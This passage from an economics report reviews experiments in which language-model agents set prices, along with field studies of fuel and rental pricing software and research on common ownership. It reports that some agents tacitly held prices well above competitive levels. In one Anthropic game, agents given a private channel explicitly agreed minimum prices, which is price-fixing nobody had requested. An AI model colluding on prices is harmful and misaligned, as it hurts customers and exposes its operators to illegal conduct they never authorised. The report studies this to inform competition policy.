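In the mixed markets, the firms that held the price up did not earn the most. When two Gemini firms faced two DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Those six cents gave the DeepSeek firms an index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini firms. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. (Lee reports the same order for the market with all four models, but the figures there put Claude slightly ahead of DeepSeek.)

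Economists call this pattern price leadership. One firm sets a high price, and the others charge a little less and take more of the customers. The pattern lasted in these markets because the leader rarely retaliated. Fish and colleagues had found the same pattern with one model and two prompts, so the roles don't depend on using models from two vendors.

The profits also suggest which models firms would choose. If all four firms run Gemini, two that switched together to Claude would raise their index from 0.72 to 0.95. If all four run Claude, two that switched together to Gemini would raise theirs from 0.79 to 0.88. Once the market is split between Gemini and Claude, neither pair would gain by switching to any other model in the experiment. Firms looking only at profit would therefore end up using two vendors, in the market with the highest collusion index in the experiment. Some of these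 differences are small, and the results don't show what a single firm would do, because Lee ran no markets with three firms on one model and one on another. Still, they suggest that firms seeking high prices don't all have to use the same vendor.

### Unequal goals, data and software

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that differences between sellers weaken collusion. Their theory starts with how patient the sellers are. In the price game from the start of the report, a firm that undercuts gains 0.5 once, then loses 1 in every later round if the rival responds by pricing low forever. Undercutting therefore leaves the firm worse off only if it values the next round's profit at least a third as much as this round's. Both firms must be that patient for collusion to last, because one impatient firm is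 enough to end it. If the rival notices a cut only half the time, the threshold rises to a half.

The experiments used the two-firm market again, mostly with copies of a 32-billion-parameter open model based on DeepSeek-R1. Patient agents were instructed to value the next round's profit at 95 percent of the current round's, and short-sighted agents to count only current profit. A run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Each row of the table shows the average of ten runs, and the last column compares the price with 1.47.

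| Sellers | Average price | Reported rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Two patient copies** | 1.80 | 22% |
| **Two short-sighted copies** | 1.47 | 0% |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 1.62 | 10% |
| **Only one sees the rival's past prices** | 1.58 | 7% |
| **32-billion and 14-billion model** | 1.78 | 21% |
| **Language model and fixed Q-learning program** | 1.51 | 2% |
| **Language model and Q-learning program that keeps learning** | 1.58 | 8% |
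| **Three patient copies** | 2.00 | 36% |
| **Four patient copies** | 1.63 | 11% |
| **Five patient copies** | 1.51 | 3% |

Prices fell when the agents differed in patience or in data, as the theory predicts, but they stayed above the competitive level. In one run with unequal data, the agent that couldn't see its rival's history settled on a price of 1.60 and stayed there. The better-informed agent tried a higher price, got no response, and then charged 1.55 to take some of its rival's customers.

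A larger and a smaller model took more than twice as long to settle as two copies of the same model did, but ended at nearly the same price. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as the leader because it kept its price steady while the smaller one experimented and then followed it. In the run they show, the larger model finally moved to 1.75, below the smaller one's 1.80, so the leader also took the more profitable position, unlike the Gemini firms in Lee's markets.

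Language models and Q-learning programs never settled on a common price. Keppo and colleagues argue that the two kinds of software cannot interpret each other's signals. But the researchers had trained the Q-learning programs against other Q-learning programs before the test, and Calvano and colleagues found that such programs do badly at first with any new opponent. The experiment therefore can't show whether the failure came from pairing different kinds of software or from pairing unfamiliar opponents.

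Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two firms, which understates the increases in larger markets. With the same demand formula, the competitive price is 1.37 for three firms, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Measured against those prices, the increases are about 46, 23 and 15 percent. The three-firm price of 2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for three firms. Four firms raised prices by about the same percentage as two. For markets that didn't settle, such as those with five firms, the table gives the lowest price any seller charged in the final round, so the true average was higher. More competitors made agreement slower and weaker, but five sellers were still some way from competing fully.

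A smaller check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition, makes the collusion look less fragile than the title suggests. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average. With unequal patience the price was 2.00, and with unequal data 2.09. Keppo and colleagues point out that differences again lowered prices, and for customers that is an improvement. But all three prices are above the two-firm monopoly price. If both sellers charged the average, the demand formula gives a collusion index of about 0.14 for the equal pair, 0.96 with unequal patience and 0.83 with unequal data. The equal agents had overshot, and the differences between the others brought them back toward the price a cartel would choose. (An instruction to avoid collusion had a much larger effect on this model, pushing prices down to about cost in most conditions.)

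### A different vendor or a different business

The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments held different things constant. Lee changed the vendor but gave every firm the same goal and data. In their tests of patience and data, Keppo and colleagues gave both firms the same model and changed the goal or the data. The two studies overlap in the test of model size, where firms used different models with the same instructions and information, and prices stayed high in both studies.

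A firm that switches vendors still wants long-run profit and can still see its rivals' prices, so switching may do little for customers unless the new model behaves very differently. Two firms that share a model can still compete if one of them needs cash this quarter or has no feed of its rival's prices. To judge the risk in a particular market, it is more useful to know what the firms have told the software to do and what data it receives than which vendor supplies it.

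Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, but the average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 without that instruction. The agents wrote about price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future. Keppo and colleagues got their effect with a much larger change, cutting the weight on future profit from 95 percent to zero. Small differences in how much two real firms care about the future may therefore not protect customers.

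Prices also depend on how a product presents the market to the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and the competitive price is about equal to cost. Pairs of agents kept prices high when each agent saw the full record of both firms' prices and chose a price every round. Prices moved toward the competitive level when each model instead received a summary of its own past profits and, every 25 rounds, issued a set of probabilities from which ordinary software drew the prices. The second setup is also far cheaper to run, which gives sellers of low-value goods a reason to prefer it.

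Pairing agents with different setups did not reliably restore competition. When an agent with the full record was paired with one that couldn't see its rival's prices, the first often posted a high price and the second learned to charge just under it. The first agent occasionally cut its price briefly to win customers, then raised it again. Prices never settled, but both firms could keep theirs above cost. Two firms that buy different products built on the same foundation model could end up in any of these situations.

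### Shared instructions and open channels

In most of these experiments, the firms share a model, but their results are not pooled. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tests a setup closer to a vendor that learns from all its clients. Two sellers used the same instructions, and after each set of simulated markets, another language model read both sellers' complete records and rewrote the instructions to improve profits. Tian barred that model from using the instructions as a secret channel between the sellers.

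After three rewrites, the sellers' prices were steadier and their profits more evenly divided. Each seller's profit was significantly closer to its monopoly level, but total profit did not change significantly. The improved instructions included advice to keep price differences stable and avoid ties, and they also worked in markets the rewriting model had not seen. Prices were already above the competitive level before the first rewrite, so they had limited room to rise. The experiment gives some support to the idea that pooled records help a vendor's clients coordinate, but less to the idea that these records make collusion much more profitable.

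Anthropic put three to eight of its agents in a pricing game with identical wholesale costs of 10 and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents given a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, which is price-fixing, although no user had asked for it. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war would only reduce everyone's margins and offered to coordinate who would serve which customers.

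Without the channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but it doesn't report how high the prices were or how many games it ran. Sellers with identical costs and goods would also match prices under perfect competition, so matching prices alone don't prove collusion. The private-channel result is more convincing, and suggests that the other experiments may understate the risk of collusion where agents from rival firms can contact each other, for instance to arrange deliveries.

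### How the test markets differ from real ones

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old. Lee used the cheapest product of each vendor and expects the ranking of models to go out of date quickly. GPT-5.2 is the most capable model in the two-firm tests described here, and newer flagships have already replaced it. The results are therefore a poor guide to which vendors' current models charge higher prices, but the finding that models differ this much under identical instructions is more likely to last.

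Nearly all the experiments simulate customers with a single fixed formula, and firms usually have equal costs. Fish and colleagues tried random shifts in demand and a better product for one firm, and prices stayed high. But the shifts were small, and both sellers could still see each other's exact prices. A real seller often can't tell whether sales fell because a rival gave someone a private discount or because demand dropped. The test with unequal data suggests that such uncertainty would make high prices harder to maintain.

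No new firm could enter any of these markets. In the Gemini markets where prices stayed at 3.00, a newcomer charging half as much would have won nearly all the customers. There was also no manager to notice that sales had collapsed and switch off the software. Prices that extreme would probably not last long in a real business. A price of 1.80 where competition would give 1.47 could last longer, because the firm's accounts would look healthy and nobody inside it would have a reason to complain.

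## Studies of markets where firms bought pricing software

Firms in real markets choose their own pricing software, often for reasons that also affect their prices, whereas in an experiment the researcher assigns it. Outsiders also may not know which firms bought a program or from which vendor. Much of the work in a field study goes into getting around these two problems, but field studies cover real customers, unequal costs and managers who can overrule the software.

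### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies pricing software that became widely available in Germany in 2017. It uses detailed public data on petrol prices, which German stations are required to disclose.

No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from changes in behavior. They looked at how many times a day each station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly its prices followed crude oil costs and local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which it changed most sharply. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations passed this test, according to a summary by two of the researchers that is also titled *Algorithmic Pricing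 and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the tools were spreading, judging by vendors' publicity.

A station might buy software because its local market is changing, so a simple comparison could attribute the effects of that change to the software. The researchers therefore relied on decisions by brand headquarters, which may help stations pay for new technology and may have little to do with conditions at any one station. They measured this support by the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. The pump price rose by a much smaller percentage because most of it is fuel costs and tax.

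Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. Better forecasts should help a station whether or not it has rivals, so they alone do not easily explain an increase that occurs only where there are rivals. The result also answers a possible objection to the headquarters method, that a brand might have raised its margins everywhere when it bought software, because its isolated stations would then have raised theirs too. Isolated stations may still have benefited from the software. The data cover prices but not litres sold, so they would not show whether a station sold more fuel at the same margin.

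In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40 percent, compared with markets where no station had adopted, and say this is in line with earlier estimates of what coordination does to petrol margins. (The figures of 9 and 28 percent that some papers quote come from a 2020 draft by Assad and co-authors.)

The stations' reactions to each other suggest a reason. Once all the stations in a market had adopted the software, each became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Neither station gains much from a cut if both respond within minutes, but if only one does, it still has a reason to undercut because it can take customers from its slower rival.

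This evidence is partly circular, because the researchers used a faster response to competitors as one of four signs that a station had adopted the software. Stations classified as adopters would therefore tend to respond faster whatever the software did. The difference between price cuts and price increases is more informative, because the classification did not require it.

The data do not show whether rival stations used the same vendor. Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, which makes a common vendor plausible in some towns. Margins could have risen because a shared program took both rivals into account when setting prices, or because it made the same errors for both. Separate programs could also have raised margins if each learned that rivals respond quickly to price cuts, as in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues.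 Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities survey stations about their software, which would help separate these explanations. They also say that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any fuel brand or vendor, so the pattern looks more like tacit collusion than an agreement.

### Fuel prices in Sweden

*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) covers the Swedish petrol market from 2021 to 2023. Friberg had records of which algorithm each station used and when, so did not have to infer this. Only a handful of stations used AI. After adopting it, they changed their prices far more often and charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand, but their margins were somewhat lower on average.

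The Swedish result looks like a forecasting gain without weaker competition. It also resembles Harrington's prediction that software from a vendor maximising its licence income will make prices follow demand more closely without raising the average. It doesn't contradict the German result. In Germany, margins did not rise when only some of the stations in a market had adopted, and Sweden had so few AI stations that most of them presumably competed with stations that used something else. The AI stations were also too few to settle what would happen if AI pricing spread.

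Most Swedish stations use simpler programs that follow fixed rules, and three of the four major chains get theirs from outside providers. Among stations with only one competitor within a ten-minute drive, these programs appeared to respond to price cuts faster than staff did, so quick responses don't require AI. The Swedish Competition Authority (2024) describes a market in which four companies sell about three-quarters of the fuel, publish their prices and follow each other closely. The software may only automate what the companies would do anyway.

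### Price increases without a shared tool

Unequal software among rivals can itself raise prices. According to Lee, a 2023 study by Brown and MacKay showed that when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology, prices rise for all sellers.

The demand formula from Wu and Zeevi's example shows how this can happen. If two sellers set their prices at the same moment, each charges 1.56. If one is slower and knows that the other will always respond with its own most profitable price, the slow seller has less reason to cut its price, because the fast one will follow. Its most profitable price is then 1.63, and the fast seller responds with 1.58. Both earn more than before, and the fast seller earns more than the slow one. Neither has made a threat or an agreement, and they share no software. The price increases are only about 4 and 1 percent, so a study like the German one could miss them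 in markets where a single station had adopted pricing software.

On Amazon, sellers of the same product compete for the "Buy Box", the offer displayed most prominently, and many use software to adjust their prices. Lee cites Musolff (2022) as finding patterns in these prices that are consistent with tacit collusion. Hillenbrand and colleagues explain that such tools usually follow simple if-then rules, such as matching or undercutting a competitor. They distinguish these tools from predictive programs, which calculate prices from large outside datasets and are sold to landlords and petrol stations. Because the simple rules don't forecast anything, better predictions are unlikely to explain any increase in Amazon prices. But neither case provides much evidence about shared models, because two sellers can react to each other's prices just as quickly with programs from different vendors.

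### Apartment rents in the United States

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, come closest to observing a shared tool in use, because they know which program each landlord's management company used. The two dominant programs were RealPage's YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which a competitor sold until RealPage bought it in December 2017. RealPage settled a federal antitrust case over its software in November 2025.

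Calder-Wang and Kim collected adoption dates for pricing software from conference surveys, press releases and social media. They combined these dates with yearly rent and occupancy records from 2005 to 2019 for large apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019, the records covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. That year, all of the 20 largest management companies used pricing software, as did the managers of about a third of the apartments. Managers could change the recommended rents but reportedly accepted them 80 to 90 percent of the time.

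The occupancy figures help distinguish better forecasts from weaker competition. When demand falls, a landlord who notices early cuts the rent and keeps more apartments full, while slower landlords keep charging last year's rent and lose tenants. When demand recovers, the same landlord raises the rent sooner and accepts more vacancies. Landlords who maximise their joint profit would keep rents high and accept vacancies whether demand is strong or weak. The table lists the predictions, including what should happen to users of the software as more of their neighbors adopt it.

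| | Better forecasts, weak demand | Better forecasts, strong demand | Joint-profit pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users' rents, compared with non-users'** | Lower | Higher | Same or higher |
| **Users' occupancy, compared with non-users'** | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| **Users' rents as more neighbors adopt** | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| **Users' occupancy as more neighbors adopt** | Falls | Rises | Falls |

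A recession is therefore the best time to look for forecasting gains. In a boom, both explanations predict that users will have higher rents and more vacancies than non-users, so a simple comparison of the two groups can't distinguish between the explanations.

### Rents in the recession and the recovery

Buildings whose landlords bought the software were 15 years newer on average than other buildings and about twice as likely to be in the top quality class. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore compared buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area, and found no sign that the two groups' rents were already diverging before adoption.

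In 2009, at the depth of the recession, users of the pricing software charged nearly 4 percent less than similar non-users. By 2015, they charged almost 3 percent more, and their occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower. Users' rents were also lower where unemployment rose more. The software, or the managers who chose it, therefore adjusted rents to demand more quickly, and tenants benefited from this better forecasting when demand was weak.

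The evidence that users also filled more apartments in the recession is weaker. The main estimate for 2009 is a 0.4-point increase in occupancy, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Calder-Wang and Kim also ran a version that predicts a building's adoption from how common the software was in other cities where its management company operated. That version gives a much larger rent cut in 2009, about 16 percent, but no increase in occupancy. The study's records of who manages each building date from 2019, so it may wrongly count some buildings as early adopters. Calder-Wang and Kim expect such errors to understate the differences between users and non-users.

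### Neighbors with the same program

Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing users across neighborhoods. Where a larger share of apartments used the same program, its users charged more and had more vacancies. They estimate that when YieldStar's share of a neighborhood rises by 50 percentage points, rents in YieldStar buildings rise by about 2 percent and occupancy falls by 2 points. For LRO, the same change raises rents by about 3.6 percent and lowers occupancy by 2.8 points.

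Better forecasts should move rents and occupancy in the same direction as adoption spreads, so they cannot explain rising rents and falling occupancy on their own. Higher demand for a neighborhood should also raise both, but a neighborhood that becomes fashionable may attract new apartment towers, which are often run by large companies that use the software. Rents would rise because the area is more desirable, while the added supply would leave more apartments empty.

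The share of neighbors using the *other* program had no significant effect on rents or occupancy at this scale. If new towers fully explained the results, it shouldn't matter which program they used, so this is the study's best evidence that sharing a particular program matters, and not just using one. The pattern is less clear across the larger areas covered by postal codes, where LRO's share was associated with lower occupancy in YieldStar buildings, and YieldStar's share with higher occupancy in LRO buildings. Calder-Wang and Kim stress a different doubt, that landlords' costs may have risen in the same places where adoption did, which would raise rents and lower occupancy without any coordination.

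### Testing own-profit against joint-profit pricing

In a more formal test that deals with costs directly, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between apartments. They found that a building loses about 3 percent of its tenants if it alone raises rent by 1 percent, but if all the buildings in the data do so, together they lose about 1.3 percent.

Researchers can use such estimates to calculate the markup over cost that a landlord would choose at any profit weight, meaning how much the landlord counts the profit of others who use the same program relative to its own. The weight is 0 if each landlord maximises only its own profit and 1 if the program's users maximise their joint profit. Subtracting this markup from the actual rent gives the cost the landlord must have had if the assumed weight is correct.

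Suppose two similar buildings both charge $1,500, but the first has several close substitutes nearby that use the same pricing program and the second has none. Competition should reduce the first building's markup, so the own-profit theory can explain the equal rents only if that building has higher costs. One such case is weak evidence, but if explaining rents in many neighborhoods requires the same assumption, and nothing else suggests that costs depend on how many similar buildings are nearby, joint-profit pricing is the better explanation.

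The test compares the two theories, and a statistic above 1.96 significantly favors joint-profit pricing. The table gives the results for a profit weight of 1.

| Landlords tested | Years | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| **LRO users** | 2009–2017 | 2.21 |
| **YieldStar users** | 2009–2017 | 2.82 |
| **Users of both after the merger, as one group** | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |
| **LRO users with YieldStar users** | 2009–2017 | 0.46 |

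The paper's text gives 2.67 and 2.93 for the first two results, which are also significant. Before the merger, rents fit joint-profit pricing among users of the same program better than they fit competition. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between the two programs' users, although the statistic at a profit weight of 0.1 was 1.92, just below the threshold. This doesn't prove that the two groups competed fully.

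The merger put two rival programs under one owner, which could have made it a useful natural experiment, but RealPage says it kept the programs' databases separate. Calder-Wang and Kim found that the merger had no significant effect on rents or occupancy. This result is consistent with their finding of coordination if RealPage ran the programs separately, but it would also be expected if there had been no coordination.

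### What $25 a month measures

In 2019, the average markup was $24.90 a month higher under joint-profit pricing than under own-profit pricing, a difference equal to 1.4 percent of the average rent of $1,798 in the ten cities.

A rough calculation shows why the difference isn't larger. Of every 100 tenants who leave a building because of its rent, about 79 move to rental housing outside the data and 21 move to another building in it. If a sixth of those 21 choose a building that uses the same program, the group keeps three or four of the 100 tenants. With a markup of about a third of the rent, or $600, each departure costs the group about $21 less than it costs the landlord alone. Landlords who maximised joint profit would therefore raise the rent by about $21. A vendor has little power to raise rents if most of its clients' tenants can move to buildings that don't use its software.

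Calder-Wang and Kim presented a headline figure of $53 at a Federal Trade Commission conference six days after the date of their paper. For that figure, they assumed that the merged RealPage coordinated rents among all its clients, though they say in the paper that this had not clearly happened by 2019. The figure is therefore better read as a projection than as an estimate of what tenants paid. Both figures depend on the demand estimates and on the conclusion that users priced jointly.

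Calder-Wang and Kim also multiply the $24.90 by the 4.2 million apartments that use the software nationwide and report a total of $1.5 billion a year, although their monthly total of $105 million comes to about $1.26 billion a year. They consider their estimate a lower bound because landlords without the software would probably also raise rents when users did. However, the national total assumes that the average for ten cities holds everywhere.

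*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers (2024), gives a larger estimate of the cost of coordination, about $70 a month, or 4 percent of rent, in buildings that use RealPage's software. This estimate is not independent, because the Council calculated it using an earlier draft by Calder-Wang and Kim, as its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) explains. Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised the relevant demand estimates. The Council also counted users of both programs together, so the fairer comparison is with $53.

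All of these figures leave out the software's effects other than coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that non-users' markups were about 50 percent above the most profitable level from 2009 to 2011, and 20 to 30 percent below it from 2012. In Seattle in 2009, the software therefore lowered its users' rents overall, because quicker adjustment reduced rents by more than coordination raised them. By 2019, both effects raised rents. It is a little surprising that thousands of landlords would undercharge by that much for eight years, so the gap may partly reflect costs or goals that the model leaves out.

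### How joint-profit rents could arise

Calder-Wang and Kim did not have access to the programs' code, and in their slides they describe the results as "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". Rents that look coordinated could result from deliberate design or from a statistical error.

RealPage says that its software uses pooled, anonymised rent data to estimate how sensitive tenants are to price. If many clients raise their rents at the same time, the software could underestimate that sensitivity. The same error can lead sellers to the monopoly price in Wu and Zeevi's model. Calder-Wang and Kim list such errors among the possible causes, along with algorithms that learn to coordinate and code deliberately written to maximise joint profit. Tenants would pay the same in each case, but only the last would involve a plan to raise rents.

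Vacant apartments are also hard to interpret, because leaving one empty for a while can be profitable even without coordination. A landlord who signs a one-year lease today can't rent the apartment to someone who would pay more next month. Calder-Wang and Kim acknowledge this problem but lack the detailed data on lease lengths to measure how much the software shifts rentals between months. Their model accounts for landlords planning ahead only indirectly, by letting costs rise with occupancy at different rates for software users and non-users. A 2026 paper by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol focuses on this planning. In a commentary that draws on that paper, PYMNTS argues that limited space can explain why the estimated effect of coordination is small. When nearly every building is full, rivals have little room for tenants who leave, so landlords lose few tenants to each other and gain little by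 coordinating.

The same theory predicts that sharing occupancy data can strengthen competition, according to the abstract reproduced in Managerial Econ's *Algorithmic Pricing Paper by some middling economist* (2026). Landlords who know how many apartments are empty compete under current conditions rather than those of an average month. This prediction comes from a model, not from rental data, and it doesn't explain why users charged more where more of their neighbors had the same program.

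Pooled information could still account for part of the effect. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the effect of pooled information on RealPage rents from the effect of collusion. In theory, sharing information can change prices even when every landlord maximises only its own profit. The distinction matters for foundation models because two landlords who ask the same chatbot what rent to charge share a model but not the kind of information that RealPage's clients pooled, unless the vendor collects and uses their leasing records.

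## What research on shareholders who own rival firms adds

Research on common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in several competing firms, centers on the same profit weight that Calder-Wang and Kim tested on landlords. A common owner is linked to several rivals at once, like a vendor whose clients compete. Economists have disagreed since 2014 about whether common ownership raises prices, even though shareholdings, air fares and supermarket prices are much easier to observe than what two firms' AI models have in common.

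### One owner behind two rivals

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, explain the idea with two firms of equal size. If one undercuts the other, it wins customers, but prices in the market fall, so the rival loses more than the price-cutter gains. An investor who owns only the price-cutter gains, but one with equal stakes in both firms loses money and would rather they set prices like two divisions of one company.

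Rival firms often share large shareholders. At the end of 2016, the seven largest shareholders of American Airlines held almost half its stock, and all seven were also among the ten largest shareholders of Southwest Airlines. Allegiant Air was an exception, because its largest shareholder was an individual who held a fifth of its stock and had no large holding in the other airlines.

Economists describe a firm's goal under common ownership as its own profit plus a profit weight times its rival's profit. Suppose two firms have zero costs, and each sells 1 − its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price. Write p for a firm's price, q for its rival's price and w for the profit weight. The firm chooses p to maximise

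p(1 − p + 0.5q) + w × q(1 − q + 0.5p)

Raising p slightly changes the firm's own profit at a rate of 1 − 2p + 0.5q. It also sends some customers to the rival, whose profit rises at a rate of 0.5q. At the best price, 1 − 2p + 0.5q + 0.5wq equals zero. Two firms with the same weight charge the same price, which is

p = 1 ÷ (1.5 − 0.5w)

| Profit weight | Price | Sales per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
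| **0 (competition)** | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.444 |
| **0.5** | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.480 |
| **1 (monopoly)** | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

A weight of 0.5 moves the price 40 percent of the way to the monopoly level but gives the firms 64 percent of the extra profit.

These prices don't depend on any threat. If both firms charge 1.00 and one cuts its price to 0.75, its profit rises from 0.50 to 0.56, while its rival's falls from 0.50 to 0.38. A firm with a weight of 1 would not make that cut even if the rival would never retaliate, so the strict definition of collusion does not cover these prices.

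If one firm has a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 0, the first charges 0.86 and earns 0.43, slightly less than under competition. The second charges 0.71 and earns 0.51. An investor who owns both firms still gains, but one who owns only the first would want its managers to stop giving weight to the rival's profit.

### From shareholdings to weights

Researchers calculate the weights from share registers. The weight that firm A places on firm B's profit is

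(sum of each shareholder's control of A × stake in B) ÷ (sum of each shareholder's control of A × stake in A)

Most studies assume that a shareholder's control is proportional to its stake or votes. If one fund owns 10 percent of both A and B, and every other shareholder's stake is too small to matter, A's weight on B's profit is 0.01 ÷ 0.01, or 1. If a family also owns 20 percent of A and none of B, the weight falls to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2.

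Kellogg's is a real example. In 2016, a charitable foundation and one family together owned over a quarter of the company. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson calculate in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry* (2021) that Kellogg's weight on its rivals' profits rose from about 0.08 to 0.20 between 2007 and 2017, while General Mills' weight on Kellogg's profit was between 0.4 and 0.6.

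The formula also gives PepsiCo, which owns Quaker Oats, a weight above 1 on some rivals in some years. Taken literally, this would mean that PepsiCo's managers value a dollar of a rival's profit more than a dollar of PepsiCo's own. The weights are better read as a measure of what large shareholders might want than of how managers behave.

To summarise a whole market, economists adjust the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the standard measure of concentration. The HHI is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, in percent, so it is 5,000 for two equal firms and 10,000 for a monopoly. Azar and colleagues use a modified version (MHHI) from O'Brien and Salop (2000), which adds a term called MHHI delta. To calculate delta, they multiply each firm's market share by each rival's share and by the firm's weight on that rival, then add up the results. If two equal firms have weights of 0.5, delta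 is 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.5, or 2,500, and the MHHI is 7,500. With weights of 1, the MHHI is 10,000, as if the firms had merged.

### Air fares

Azar and colleagues treated each US airline route as a separate market and studied fares from 2001 to 2014. By late 2014, MHHI delta averaged about 2,500 across routes. Under the merger guidelines of the time, regulators presumed that a merger was harmful if it added 200 points to the HHI of a highly concentrated market.

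"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" compared the same airline's fares on the same route over time, accounting for changes in fuel costs and in competition from low-cost airlines. Fares on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been without common ownership. Passenger numbers fell where common ownership rose, so it is unlikely that investors had simply bought into airlines whose routes were becoming more popular.

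A second test used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large fund manager. Airline shares were a small part of the deal, so the prospects of particular routes probably did not motivate it. Fares rose more on routes where combining the two portfolios increased common ownership more. The deal itself raised average fares by only about half a percent, so the test's estimate that common ownership as a whole raised fares by 10 to 12 percent is an extrapolation from a small change.

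### The dispute over market shares

MHHI delta combines shareholdings with market shares, which can change for reasons unrelated to shareholders. Suppose two airlines each give the other's profit a weight of 0.5, and the cheaper one carries 80 percent of a route's passengers. Delta is then 1,600. If the cheaper airline raises its fares and loses passengers until the market shares are equal, delta rises to 2,500. Fares and measured common ownership have both risen, although nobody has bought or sold a share. Azar and colleagues include the ordinary HHI in their regressions, which removes only part of this problem.

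Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, tested whether market shares or shareholdings produced the result. Fares rose with delta when the researchers calculated it from real market shares and placebo shareholdings, but not when they used real shareholdings and froze market shares at their level in a single quarter. They concluded that the link between common ownership and fares was probably spurious.

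The original team replied in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2022) that freezing market shares miscalculates delta when airlines enter or leave a route. If three equal airlines have weights of 0.5 and one leaves, delta should fall from 3,333 to 2,500. With frozen shares, it falls to 1,111 because each remaining airline is still assigned only a third of the passengers. Fares tend to rise when a competitor leaves, so this exaggerated fall in delta could hide a real link between shareholdings and fares.

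Their corrected version adds up the quarter-to-quarter changes in profit weights, using only airlines that served the route in both quarters. This measure was practically uncorrelated with average market shares, and fares rose with it. When they used it to isolate the part of delta that comes from shareholdings, a 2,000-point increase in delta raised fares by roughly 5 to 7 percent, compared with about 4 percent in the original regression.

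This is a good answer to the placebo test, but it doesn't prove that shareholders caused the higher fares. Investors may buy into airlines whose prospects are improving, and Azar and colleagues make no causal claim for these regressions. Dennis and colleagues also found that the link became statistically insignificant when they assumed that shareholders influence managers by threatening to sell instead of by voting. It weakened considerably when they assumed that shareholders of bankrupt airlines lose their control or their claim on profits. The bankruptcy assumption matters because at least one major airline was bankrupt in half the quarters studied. Azar and colleagues accept the calculation but object that somebody, such as the creditors, must hold those rights. Neither team has measured who holds them.

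Studies using other methods have not settled the dispute. An early critique by Kennedy and co-authors modelled airline competition directly and found no evidence that common ownership raises fares. *Research on the Competitive Consequences of Common Ownership* disputes the critique's method and reports that newer models of the same type contradict its finding.

### Breakfast cereal

Backus and colleagues first ran an airline-style regression on cereal prices. In most versions, prices were lower where MHHI delta was higher. They decline to interpret this, because they think such regressions have no clear meaning in a market where products differ.

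Instead they estimated how shoppers switch between cereals, using sales records from 26 supermarket chains in six American cities between 2007 and 2016. They then worked out the production cost that each theory of pricing implies, as Calder-Wang and Kim later did for rents. If a theory is right, the cost it implies should not vary with things that affect only demand or only other products. For example, the price of rice should not change the cost of making corn flakes.

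If managers had fully applied the weights calculated from shareholdings, prices would have been 5.4 percent higher than if each firm maximised its own profit. That is more than the 3.3 percent increase that a merger of General Mills and Kellogg's would have caused, but less than the 10.3 percent increase from a merger of the four largest firms.

However, the test clearly favored own-profit pricing. Statistics below −1.96 count against common-ownership pricing, and the preferred version of the test produced values between −4.9 and −6.0 with four sets of variables. Simpler versions that assumed straight-line relationships gave mixed results, so the conclusion depends on the more flexible method. It also depends on the assumption that manufacturers, not supermarkets, set the retail price.

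The test rejected the hypothesis that managers apply 30 percent or more of the calculated weights, but it could not distinguish smaller fractions from zero. A price increase of perhaps 1.5 percent is therefore still possible, if the effect shrinks in proportion to the fraction applied.

### Manager pay

Any theory of common ownership has to explain how a fund company influences the person who sets the price of a flight or a box of cereal. Azar and colleagues argue that no one needs to give instructions. If large shareholders never demand tougher competition, managers can enjoy what economists call a "quiet life", with less effort and high margins.

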